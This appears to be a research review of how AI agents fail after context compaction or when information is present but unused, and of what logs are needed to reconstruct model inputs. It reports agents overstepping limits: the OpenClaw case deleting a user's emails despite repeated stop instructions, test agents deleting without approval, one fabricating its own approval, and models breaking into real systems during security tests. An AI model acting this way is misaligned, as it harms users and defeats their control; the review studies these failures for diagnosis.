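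Losing a constraint does not always change what an agent does. In the software test, the model still chose the compliant one of two options at least 80 per cent of the time after compaction, compared with about 93 to 98 per cent when the researchers restated the constraint. Many of the constraints described what a sensible programmer would have done anyway.

Models also ignored constraints when their history had not been compacted. In the sessions with tools, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, chose the compliant option 46 per cent of the time if it had never received the constraint. With the constraint at the start of a full 100,000-token history, compliance was 65 per cent. After gpt-oss-120b compacted the history using Anthropic's prompt, compliance fell to 58.5 per cent. Restating the constraint right after the summary raised it to 98 per cent. By this measure, compaction lowered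 compliance by 6.5 points, and most of the shortfall from full compliance existed before compaction. Chen's agents obeyed every visible rule, but their sessions were much shorter.

### Putting the rule back

The simplest fix, which Chen calls constraint pinning, is for the harness to store each rule separately and reinsert its exact wording after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens per compaction. Agents with pinned rules completed 99 per cent of permitted requests, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was in an ordinary uncompacted history, so pinning did not make them too cautious.

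Pinning works only for rules that the harness can identify and quote, so it does not help with expectations that nobody put into words. It also leaves open how a rule should end. When a recent message purportedly from the operator withdrew the policy, violations rose from zero to 17 per cent, and labelling the rule as binding reduced this only to 10 per cent. The model receives both the policy and its withdrawal as text and cannot reliably check who wrote them. Chen proposes a separate channel for the operator's instructions.

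Wang and colleagues automated the identification step. A small language model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting instruction into a list, which the harness attaches to every later summary. The list captured 90 to 95 per cent of the constraints, and compliance rose to between 93 and 96 per cent. Asking the compactor to preserve constraints was less effective. In the chats, it raised retention from 1 to 25 per cent for one compactor and from 3 to 38 per cent for another. The list was least reliable for constraints on actions, which stop an agent from sending or deleting something without permission. It captured 88 per cent of these.

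### The OpenClaw email case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported a failure of this kind. She had connected OpenClaw to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison quotes, Yue wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and the agent lost the instruction. Her screenshots show the agent running commands to clear old mail while she told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm.

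Accounts differ even on how much of Yue's email the agent deleted. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a technology conference that the agent "deleted her entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails. It attributes the explanation about compaction to Yue.

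The evidence that compaction was the cause is Yue's own diagnosis, which may well be right, since she knew the set-up and the timing fits. But Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also reports someone's suggestion that other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, and added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." A lost instruction also would not explain why the agent ignored her later messages. The model may have received them and carried on, or the harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current work. To decide between these explanations, an auditor would need the summary and the model's exact inputs during those three minutes.

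In an experiment based on this case, Wang and colleagues gave a gpt-oss-120b agent an inbox of 460 emails and a similar instruction to suggest deletions but wait for approval. The harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens using OpenClaw's prompt. The researchers ran 20 sessions to that point, then continued each one five times with messages such as "Keep going." No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. They did so in 2 of the 25 continuations where the summary had kept the instruction and in 28 of the 75 where it had not.

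The result makes Yue's explanation plausible but does not confirm it. The 100 continuations share only 20 summaries, and an agent with no record of the instruction could take "Keep going" as permission. Missing information cannot explain all the failures in the experiment. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one of these, the agent wrote its own statement of approval. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

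### When the agent can look things up again

An agent that loses a rule usually has no reason to look for it, but ordinary facts should be easier to recover. Min and colleagues tested this with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as those for payments, music and contacts. The apps keep their data, so an agent can repeat any lookup whose result has left its context. If compaction caused harm only by permanently removing facts, it should cause little harm in AppWorld.

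The researchers examined 590 compaction points in runs by the model MiniMax-M3. At each point they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue, sometimes from the context just before compaction and sometimes from the summary plus the latest exchange. They ran 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each. Agents that continued from the summary had about 11 more blocked actions (ones where an app returned an error) per 100 first moves. From the second move on, they also repeated earlier calls more often. The agents could recover the missing information, but only after its absence caused a problem.

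A related test measured how much recent events still affected the agent's choices. The researchers sampled 24 next actions from each of several versions of the same history. They compared the resulting probabilities with those from the full history using total variation distance, which is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. After a correction for sampling noise, the distance was 0.149 when the agent had an old summary and the recent events word for word. It was 0.289 when the recent events were missing, and 0.233 when they were part of an updated summary. The updated summary thus recovered only about two fifths of the difference that the recent events made.

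Agents working from summaries also had trouble recognising that they had finished. At the last step of a task, with a budget of 2,000 tokens, they ended the run in 45 per cent of samples, compared with 67 per cent for agents with the full history and 77 per cent for agents with only the most recent messages. Min and colleagues suggest that agents use the sequence of actions and results to work out where they are in a task, and that a summary makes this harder. They acknowledge that their tests can't fully separate this effect from that of missing or distorted facts.

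### Truncation and better summaries

If recent messages matter so much, dropping the oldest ones might work as well as summarising them. On 147 AppWorld development tasks, dropping them matched or slightly beat summarising at budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summarising was clearly better only at the tightest budget, where it solved 72.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 42.2 per cent for dropping the oldest messages.

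The finding does not hold for every model and set of tasks. The same group later tested GPT-5.6 Luna in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The table shows both studies' results on the same 168 test tasks, with a budget of 4,096 tokens wherever the harness shortened the history.

| Agent | Full history | Truncation | OpenClaw's summary prompt | Improved summary prompt |
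|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.7% | 63.7% | 71.4% | 77.1% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 82.7% | 58.3% | 46.1% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1% | 53.2% | 78.6% | 84.7% |

Truncation did better than the standard summaries for Kimi but worse for the other two models, and much worse for GPT-5.6 Luna. For MiniMax-M3, truncation did better on easy and medium tasks and much worse on hard ones, which take more steps and so depend more on old results.

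The improved prompts for MiniMax-M3 and Kimi come from TRACE, a method that Min and colleagues developed from their paired continuations. It scores a summary by how many more blocked or repeated actions follow from it than from the full context. At each of 12 compaction points, the researchers generated three summaries and kept the best and the worst. A language model compared the pairs, without a record of what the agents did next, and proposed five new prompts. The researchers chose the prompt with which agents solved the most development tasks in each of two runs.

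The gains are large, but some of them may not come from better summaries. The winning prompt contains facts about AppWorld, including where to find a user's friends and how to pass access tokens. These facts may be why Kimi did slightly better with summaries than with its full history. A prompt written for one environment may also not help much in another.

### Most of the damage comes from a few summaries

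A run may include several compactions, and its final result does not identify which of them, if any, did the damage. The September study by Min and colleagues measured each one separately. For compaction k, let Hₖ be the agent's chance of success from the full context minus its chance from the summary, with no further compaction in either case. If J is the average success rate, then

J(no compaction) − J(compaction) = E[Σₖ Hₖ]

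The equation holds because, between one summary and the next, an agent behaves as it would if its history were never compacted again. The losses from individual compactions therefore add up to the total loss for the run, and an investigator can work out how much each one contributed.

The researchers estimated Hₖ at 197 compaction points from 82 AppWorld runs, using nine continuations from the full context and nine from the summary. Of the 197 compactions, 151 made the rest of the run longer, but only 12 added more than five steps. Severe harm was rare, with only 11 compactions reducing the chance of success by more than half. Two other benchmarks, of office work and customer service, also had few severe cases. Only about half of the compactions there lengthened the run, so the general small increase in run length in AppWorld may not occur elsewhere.

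A failed run that included compaction did not necessarily fail because of it. In the 15 failed runs, 43 of 67 compactions left the measured chance of success unchanged, while 27 compactions in successful runs lowered it. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, since one continuation out of nine shifts the estimate by 11 percentage points. With tighter token budgets, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts fell much faster than the share they solved at least once. A successful rerun of a failed task therefore does not rule out compaction as the cause of the failure.

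One harmful summary came from a task to add up payments from the user's coworkers. Before compaction, the agent had found 36 payments totalling 1,676 but had not yet checked which senders were coworkers. The summary left out that condition and gave 1,676 as the answer. When the agent continued from the full context, it checked the contacts and reached the correct total, 786, in all three runs, but when it continued from the summary, it submitted 1,676 at once in two of three runs. Compacting the same history three more times with the original prompt reproduced the error every time. With an improved prompt that told the compactor to preserve every condition of the task, all three agents that worked from the summaries answered correctly.

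Other harmful summaries were one-offs. The researchers replayed seven compactions that had reduced success, and in three of them, new summaries from the same prompt did not repeat the defect. An auditor who has only the original history and the compactor's prompt may therefore generate a sound summary when the agent received a faulty one, and wrongly conclude that the model had all the information it needed.

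## Why can an agent fail on information that is in its context?

Suppose the online shop's harness had not cut the order record, and the support agent had received all 2,300 characters, including "delayed: true". The agent could still have told the customer to expect the parcel on Friday. It might have overlooked the field, or considered it but given more weight to something else, such as an instruction to quote the promised date. In the developer's log, either failure could look the same as the original one, in which the field never reached the model.

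### Absent, unused and outweighed

Let e be a piece of information that the correct action a* depends on, z the model's exact input, and z∖e the same input without e. The information is absent if z does not contain e. It is unused if z contains e but the model would behave the same way without it:

M(a | z) = M(a | z∖e) for every action a

It is outweighed if e makes the correct action more likely, but the model still usually does something else:

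M(a* | z∖e) < M(a* | z) < ½

This last case resembles an incident Anthropic described, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests in 2026 and discounted evidence that the systems were real. In practice, it is hard to tell whether information was unused or outweighed, because distinguishing a small effect from none takes many samples.

Several research groups also distinguish absent information from unused information, but use different terms. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses "context miss" for an agent that claims information in its context is missing, or fails to use it when needed. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent had overlooked information in its context in 20 runs and never acquired it in 8. In AppWorld, which simulates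 phone apps, it had overlooked information in 10 runs and never acquired it in 11. One AppWorld agent had to delete a payment card from every app, but deleted it from one and never checked the others. The samples are small, and a language model labelled the AppWorld runs, so the proportions are rough.

The share of failures in which the information is missing also depends on the task. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) sorted one memory system's wrong answers by whether the relevant information was in the context. It was absent in 29 of 312 failures on questions that required a single fact, but in 35 of 56 failures on open-domain questions. In 154 of the single-fact failures, the model declined to answer although the study counted the information as present. The study was sometimes generous in counting it as present, since only 92 of those 154 contexts scored at least 0.7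 on its measure of how much relevant information they included.

Some published categories combine the two cases. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, attributes 30.2 per cent of 2,096 failures to "missing or unassembled information". That category includes both facts the agents never retrieved and facts they read but did not combine or retain, so a developer cannot tell from the figure whether to improve the agent's access to information or its use of it.

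### Asking again with only the relevant passage

An auditor who has the model's stored input can search it for e. If e is there, the auditor can then ask the model the same question with only the relevant passage in its context. If the model answers correctly, it can use the passage, and something about the original context probably interfered. A wrong answer suggests that the passage is hard to interpret or that the task is too difficult for the model.

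Without the stored input, an auditor learns less from a correct answer, because they would expect one whether the passage was missing from the original context or lost among other text. A wrong answer is still useful because it indicates that restoring the passage would not have been enough.

*Know It, Act on It* (2026) used a two-stage version of this test on 722 cases in which an agent knew a user's preference but did not act on it, such as knowing about a pollen allergy and still recommending a spring picnic in an open field. The researchers gave the model only the relevant part of the conversation, and separately gave it the preference as a plain statement. If the model acted on the preference only when it was stated plainly, it had failed to extract the preference from the conversation. If it did not act on the preference in either case, it had failed to apply information it had been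 given directly, and better retrieval would not have helped.

An auditor can test whether something outweighed the information by removing the suspected cause and leaving the information in place. Satla and Nagaraj (2026) did this in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, using 96 navigation maps. In every run the model had the full map, including the location of every reward, and in some runs it also received misleading advice about the route. Compared with no advice, the misleading advice cut the share of runs that reached the goal by about 19 percentage points for Command A and about 14 points for GPT-4.1-mini. The map was the same in both conditions, so missing information cannot explain the drop.

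### Tool results that agents received and mishandled

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, August 2025) is a detailed study of such failures in agents. It took 50 tasks from each of five benchmarks, which involved airline bookings, retail orders, file management, customer service records and medical records. It used 30 tasks from each benchmark to study failures and kept 20 to test improvements. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 produced 142 failed traces, containing 3,656 turns between agent and environment.

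The researchers divided each task into subtasks and classified each trace by the first subtask that failed. For example, to move a customer to the cheapest flight, an agent has to fetch the customer's profile, find the reservation, find the cheapest alternative and change the booking. If it picks the wrong reservation, the later steps will go wrong too, so the first error is the one to explain. The table lists the six types of failure and how the researchers changed the environment for each.

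| Failure type | What goes wrong | Change to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| State-space navigation | The agent does not find all the information it needs | Tools indicate what else is available |
| State awareness | The agent loses track of its position, such as the current folder | Tools confirm the new state after a change |
| Tool output processing | The agent has the right data but compares, calculates, selects or sorts it wrongly | Tools also return common results, such as products sorted by price |
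| Domain rule violation | The agent breaks a rule or refuses a permitted action | Tools check the rule or report what it permits |
| User instruction following | The agent does not do what the user specified | None |
| Resource exhaustion | The agent reaches its limit on turns or tokens | Tools carry out the likely next step in the same call |

Failures of navigation and state awareness made up 27 to 30 per cent of each model's failures. They dominated the medical tasks, where the tool returned only part of a patient's record by default and agents often did not realise this. In most of the other workloads, agents usually had the information they needed but failed to use it correctly.

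With GPT-4.1, mishandled tool output accounted for 25 per cent of failures in the airline tasks, 67 per cent in retail and 33 per cent in customer service records. These shares are uncertain, because the paper's own counts for GPT-4.1 on the 30 analysis tasks give 42 per cent (5 of 12), 45 per cent (5 of 11) and 17 per cent (1 of 6). The mishandled operations were simple. A third of the errors were in comparisons, such as finding the items below a certain price, and the rest were in calculations, selections and sorting.

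Song and colleagues argue that distraction caused these errors. When they gave the model only the data for an operation it had got wrong, such as a bare list of times to average, it consistently got the operation right. The model could also apply, in isolation, airline rules that it had broken during a task. They conclude that system prompts, user instructions and unrelated tool output had crowded the context and degraded the model's reasoning.

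The test is good evidence that the model could do the arithmetic, but weaker evidence that distraction was the cause. The researchers had already chosen the relevant numbers, put them in a clean list and specified the operation. During the task, the agent had to do all of this itself and could have gone wrong at any of these steps, even with little irrelevant text in its context. A stricter test would keep the agent's own wording and data format and remove only the unrelated text. The researchers also don't report how many operations they retested.

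### Changing the environment instead of the model

Song and colleagues then changed what the existing tools returned, but kept the models, prompts and tasks the same. The command for changing folders now confirmed the new folder and listed its contents. The medical tool showed how many records the agent had retrieved and how many existed, and the airline tool showed whether the rules allowed changes to each reservation. In the customer service tasks, the tool that fetched cases also calculated their average handling time.

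Average success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the workload. The average gain was 11.8 points on the tasks the researchers had studied and 7.0 points on the tasks they had set aside. The second figure is the better estimate of how much the changes would help on other tasks. With GPT-4.1, failures to process tool output fell from five to two in the airline tasks and from five to one in the retail tasks. Navigation failures in the medical tasks fell from ten to zero, but four runs then hit their limits because the agents were collecting much more data.

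These gains do not show whether distraction caused the failures, because a list already sorted by price would equally help a distracted agent and one that could not sort.

The models in the study are now old, and later work has tested changes to the environment more often than it has rechecked the failure shares. In *EnvOpt*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent reorganise another agent's environment, for example by presenting emails as plain text, without changing that agent's model or harness. They optimised the environment for Claude Haiku 4.5 and then tried it with other models on 200 office tasks.

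| Model | Success, original environment | Success, reorganised environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.8% | 35.2% |

Costs fell by at least 68 per cent for every model, but Opus 5's gain in success was fewer than three tasks. Stronger models may cope better with an awkward environment, or they may need different changes from those that suited Haiku 4.5. The gains also vary by task. *AT-AT* (2026) tested automatic edits to tools. An airline tool that returned a comparison of two times changed the agent's response, but the edits made almost no difference in retail tasks, where agents already did well.

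Newer evidence also supports making the state visible. In *A Decade in a Day* (2026), agents operated software through commands, some of which let them inspect the current state of what they were editing. When the researchers prohibited those commands, the success rate on 368 tasks fell from 72.3 to 60.3 per cent. Without them, the agents had less chance of noticing when a command succeeded but did not produce the result the user wanted.

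Jiang and colleagues instead added a second agent that steps in before the first agent changes anything. It restates relevant facts from the context, looks up missing ones, and blocks the action if it conflicts with them. On the harder AppWorld tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 42.0 to 62.6 per cent. This gain combines the effects of supplying missing information and repeating information the agent had but did not use.

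### Long contexts

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) includes a much larger version of the test with only the relevant passage. It used 306 questions about past conversations and gave models either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Chroma makes information retrieval software, so it has an interest in the result. All the models did better with the short version. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates it needed, although the dates were there. An agent's statement that information was missing is therefore poor evidence that the information was absent from its context.

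Passages that resemble the answer may be a bigger problem than the length of the context. Chroma found that accuracy fell after adding a single sentence that resembled the answer but was wrong, such as a professor's advice when the question was about a classmate's. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that such competing passages account for most of the accuracy that models lose in long-context retrieval. If this also holds for agents, the delivery dates of a customer's other orders could mislead an agent looking for one order's date more than the same amount of unrelated text would.

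For agents, the number of steps may matter more than the amount of text. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared ordinary runs with runs in which the researchers had compressed or padded the context. In ordinary runs, each doubling of the number of dependent steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. Compressing the context made the decline significantly faster, with a factor of 0.50. Padded runs were less successful overall, but their factor of 0.67 was not significantly different from that of ordinary runs.

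An agent can also stop following rules that are still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session. Near the start, each model read a file with eight formatting rules, of which three were requirements and five were prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73 per cent of trials at turn 5, 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time.

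Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but the detailed results, which cover four of the models, do not all fit this pattern. At turn 25 Mistral still obeyed the prohibition on the word "however" in every trial, and Gemma 4 31B hardly broke any rule at any stage. Qwen 3.5 included one required closing tag in fewer than half of the trials. The model's own replies may explain part of the pattern, because each reply that includes the incident number or uses bullet points gives the model an example to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate this effect from a weakening of the original instruction.

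The kind of added text mattered here too. Gamage gave the models descriptions of 20 extra tools, which made violations more common. Two of the models also received neutral padding of similar length, which produced an increase 38 per cent as large in one and no increase in the other. All eight rules concerned formatting, so Gamage did not test whether compliance with a rule against disclosing passwords would decline at the same rate.

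### Who appears to have written the text

The same words can affect a model differently depending on where they appear to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning. They kept the tasks in which the model continued without objecting, and then asked it to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they also added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user's message, a tool's response or an entry in a memory block. The experiment covered 12 combinations of nine models and three kinds of problem.

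In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of these labels significantly raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the claim, with significant increases of 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim 17 per cent of the time without a copy, 33 to 40 per cent when neutral marks such as brackets set the copy apart, and 70 per cent when the copy was in the memory block. In a separate control, a second copy inside the model's own reasoning added only 7 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from the label, and some from making the claim stand out.

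Final answers hardly changed, because the models often worked out the correct value without mentioning the error. An auditor who finds no objection in a trace therefore can't assume the model relied on the false claim.

The apparent source did affect answers in another test, which used problems that the models had originally solved. Qwen2.5-72B repeated a false claim in its final answer about 83 per cent of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3 per cent of the time when the claim came from a user, a tool or the memory block. Adding an instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate for the memory block to 70 per cent, even though Qwen could do the arithmetic.

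These effects vary between models. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B rejected 77 per cent of the false claims without a copy and showed no significant improvement with one. Satla and Nagaraj found that models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another model. But in a matched test of correction, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer, regardless of which model the prompt attributed it to.

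### Weak evidence and poor use of evidence

The delayed parcel and the false sum each have a clear right answer. But agents often have only suggestive evidence, and an agent that does not act on it may be behaving sensibly. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the strength of the evidence separately from the agents' use of it. The agents played Werewolf, in which three of nine players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. The software gave each agent only the information its role allowed, so the researchers knew exactly what each player could have known.

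A separate program followed the game from each player's position and estimated the probability that every other player was a werewolf. The researchers then calculated two quantities:

separation = average probability assigned to real werewolves − average probability assigned to other players

consistency = share of relevant decisions in which the agent chose the program's top suspect

When every agent received the estimates, consistency was only 0.21. This does not by itself show that agents neglected useful evidence, because the figure includes the werewolves, who know their teammates and have little reason to attack them. When only the non-werewolves received the estimates, their consistency was 0.37. Separation in those games was just 0.043, which means the estimates barely distinguished werewolves from other players, so a player who ignored them was not necessarily making a mistake.

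Gao and colleagues also tried a prompt that pressed agents harder to follow the estimates. Consistency rose only from 0.25 to 0.28, and the good side's win rate fell from 41 to 36 per cent, which is within the margin of error for 80 games per version. They suggest that making agents follow a weak recommendation can turn uncertainty into false confidence.

The estimates may still have helped. In 200 matched pairs of games, the good side won 39.0 per cent of the time when all agents had the estimates and 20.5 per cent when none did. But it won more often when only the werewolves had them (31 per cent) than when only the good side did (25 per cent). That is hard to explain if the estimates simply helped players identify werewolves, and Gao and colleagues leave the mechanism unresolved.

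### Why adding information may not help

Adding a fact may be the right repair when it is missing from the context. When the fact is there but unused or outweighed, more text can bury it further and can also use up the agent's budget, as happened in the medical tasks. Putting the fact in a more usable form or closer to the decision may work better, as Wang and colleagues did when they restated users' instructions right after a summary.

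An agent can even do better without its raw history. Chattopadhayay and Halder built a program that used each observation to update the probabilities of the possible states of the world, and showed the model only those probabilities. On two test problems, this agent earned higher returns and made more consistent decisions than agents that worked from the history. The program needed a mathematical model of how the environment behaves, which most developers of real agents don't have. Without one, they have to use their judgement to decide what to leave out, and may remove something the agent needs.

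## What must be recorded to reconstruct the model's input, and how much does it help?

Many logs, like the one in the late parcel case, do not include the model's exact input. A developer can avoid this by saving every request to the model, or enough other information to rebuild each request later.

### Intercepting each request

The most direct method is to copy the request on its way to the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, did this to build TraceElephant, a collection of failed agent runs. They routed each agent system's requests through a small program of their own. The program saved each request, including its messages and sampling settings, and forwarded it to the model. It then saved the response and returned it to the agent system. They did not change the agents' code or prompts.

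Other tools make the copy at a different point. The software in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) replaces the "send" function of httpx, a Python library for web requests, so it covers any agent that uses httpx but no others. *AgentSight* (Zheng, 2025) describes a monitor that runs outside the agent's program, which suits an investigator who can't change the agent's code. It reads the encrypted traffic between agent and model and records what the agent's commands do to the rest of the computer, with a slowdown of less than 3 per cent.

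A copy of the request shows what the model received, but not what the harness had already removed. An auditor therefore needs several other items as well, as the late parcel case illustrates.

| What to store | What it would show about the late parcel |
|---|---|
| Every message in the request, in order | The model received 2,000 characters of the order record |
| Tool definitions | Whether the lookup tool had an option to fetch the rest |
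| Model version and settings | What to use when running the same decision again |
| Raw tool output | The database returned 2,300 characters, including "delayed: true" |
| Each edit by the harness, with its rule and its source | A size limit removed the last 300 characters of this particular lookup |

Developers can easily overlook the last item, and it is hard to reconstruct afterwards. In a long run the agent may look up the same order several times, and a chronological log does not show which result a later passage came from. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries to recover such links from finished logs. The software first looks for exact matches, such as a file name that appears in one tool's output and in a later call. It then collects weaker candidates, such as shared values or search terms, and has a language model decide which to accept. It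 keeps exact and inferred links distinguishable, so a reader can discount the guesses. Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 traces, but describe the results only as promising. A harness that records the source of each passage as it assembles the context makes this guesswork unnecessary.

### Rebuilding the input from a journal

Each request in a run repeats most of the one before, so saving them all in full is wasteful. Some harnesses instead save each change once, in a journal that they only ever add to, and compute the model's context from the journal. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a harness of this kind from Amazon. Its journal begins with the system prompt and then records messages, tool calls, results and any rewinding of the conversation. If Lₜ is the journal up to decision t, and φᵥ is version v of the code that turns a journal into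 text, then

zₜ = φᵥ(Lₜ, nₘ)

where nₘ stands for some notes that L3M adds to each request, depending on which model m will receive it. The journal contains neither these notes nor the version number. As Eisenach and colleagues point out, anyone who wants the exact request has to get both from elsewhere. An auditor who applied this month's code to last month's journal could end up with a text that no model ever received.

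The journal must also include the result of every step that could turn out differently in a rerun, such as the summary the agent received after compaction and the model's responses. *SenWorld* (2026), a simulator whose characters are language models, derives all its own random choices from one stored number, the seed. The seed does not control the outside model's version, sampling or retries, so a run is reproducible only if someone also saved the model's responses and settings.

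Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, saves each model response under a hash of the request that produced it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice two different texts never have the same one. During a replay, the software rebuilds each request, computes its hash and looks up the saved response without calling the model. In strict mode, it stops at the first event that differs from the original run. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a rebuilt input is correct, but can't recover the input from the hash alone. In Nakajima's demonstration, two runs, each with 103 model calls, produced identical logs, but all the responses came from stored files, so this tested the replay software and not the recording of a live model.

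A journal can also mark which entries the model could receive. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which developers use to build coding agents, separates events that can go to the model from internal ones. It also has a separate event type for summaries of events dropped from the model's input. Writing an event takes less than a millisecond.

The intercepted copy is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on correct code to rebuild the input. The journal takes less space and records where each passage came from. A harness could get most of both advantages by keeping a journal and a hash of every request it sent.

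### What ordinary logs contain

Many developers record agents with general monitoring tools, which follow shared conventions about what to store. One of these, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, requires the operation type and provider name for each model call, and recommends recording the temperature setting and the number of input and output tokens. The messages, system instructions and model output are "opt-in", so they are recorded only if the developer turns them on. The standard advises against storing tool definitions by default because they can be large, and it allows recording software to truncate messages. A log that follows the defaults could therefore include the number of tokens the model received but none of the text.

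An auditor can still use the token count to check a rebuilt input. According to the standard, the count should include all types of input token, so a large difference between it and the length of the rebuilt input would suggest that something is missing.

OpenInference, a set of conventions that builds on OpenTelemetry, has the opposite default. According to Arize AI's documentation, it records inputs unless a developer turns on settings that hide them. Two companies could therefore both say they trace their agents' model calls when only one has the inputs. These defaults may also change, since OpenTelemetry labels its conventions as still in development and has moved them to a separate repository.

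### What stays on the provider's servers

Interception misses changes the provider's server makes after the request arrives, as with Codex's system message and Anthropic's context editing. Some services also store the conversation history on the provider's side, so a request may contain little more than an identifier and the newest message. OpenTelemetry's conventions mention two examples, agent sessions on Amazon's Bedrock and threads in OpenAI's Assistants interface.

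*AgentArmor* (2025), a defence against malicious instructions, notes that cloud services for models such as GPT and Claude sometimes hide the model's reasoning too. A developer may then be unable to check whether the model received its earlier reasoning, which was the crucial question in the Claude Code fault.

A developer can reduce the problem by keeping the history locally, sending all of it with each request, and storing whatever the server reports about its edits. For the rest, the developer has to rely on the provider. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can avoid the problem by saving the final sequence of tokens.

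### Full traces and output-only traces

TraceElephant measures how much the inputs help in finding the cause of a failure. It contains 220 failed runs, drawn from 380 runs of three systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85 of the failures. Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team, produced 91, and the coding agent SWE-agent produced 44. Each trace includes the complete input and output of every step, raw tool logs, the agents' configuration and the system's code.

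Three experienced developers labelled each failure with the component responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. This step can come after the first visible mistake. For example, if one agent makes up a fact and another is supposed to check it, the decisive step is the one where the checker misses the error. The developers agreed fairly well when labelling independently, with scores of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They settled disagreements by discussion.

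Chen and colleagues then gave the traces to a GPT-4o agent that could list all the outputs, open individual steps and submit an answer. The agent also had the correct answer to the original task, or the test results for coding tasks. The researchers repeated the experiment with parts of the record removed. "Metadata" in the table covers the task instruction, the agents' configuration and the system's design.

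| Record available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper's abstract says that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is the relative gain at the step level, where accuracy rises from 17% to 30%. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or roughly 29 more of the 220 failures. At the component level, the relative gain is 22% and the absolute gain is 12 percentage points.

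The inputs account for much of the difference, but they help more when the trace also has metadata. Adding them raised step accuracy by 11 points when the trace already had metadata and by 6 points when it did not. One plausible reason is that it is hard to tell what is missing from a component's input without knowing what the component was supposed to do.

Even with the full trace, the agent named the wrong step 70 per cent of the time. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where accuracy was 8 per cent for failures in the first third of a run and 52 per cent for those in the last third. Letting the agent rerun suspect steps with altered input raised overall accuracy only to 33 per cent. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better.

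The score is also limited as evidence about observation gaps, because the labels identify a step and a component but not whether the component had the information it needed. In the late parcel case, an answer could correctly name the reply to the customer without establishing whether the model overlooked the delay or never received it. Chen and colleagues argue, surely rightly, that stored inputs make it possible to tell these two cases apart, but they did not measure how often anyone did so correctly.

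### Who&When

The main earlier benchmark, Who&When (2025), has 184 failures annotated with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Its traces contain the agents' outputs, sometimes including snippets of reasoning and descriptions of tool calls, but not the prompt and history that led to each output. A reader can therefore follow the order of events but can't see what information each agent had when it acted.

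Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 per cent of the 184 cases, or about 39, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from these outputs. In one example, the cause was ambiguous until they ran the original system again to recover the missing inputs, which let them locate the step responsible. The estimate is their own judgement of a competing benchmark, so it is best treated as rough.

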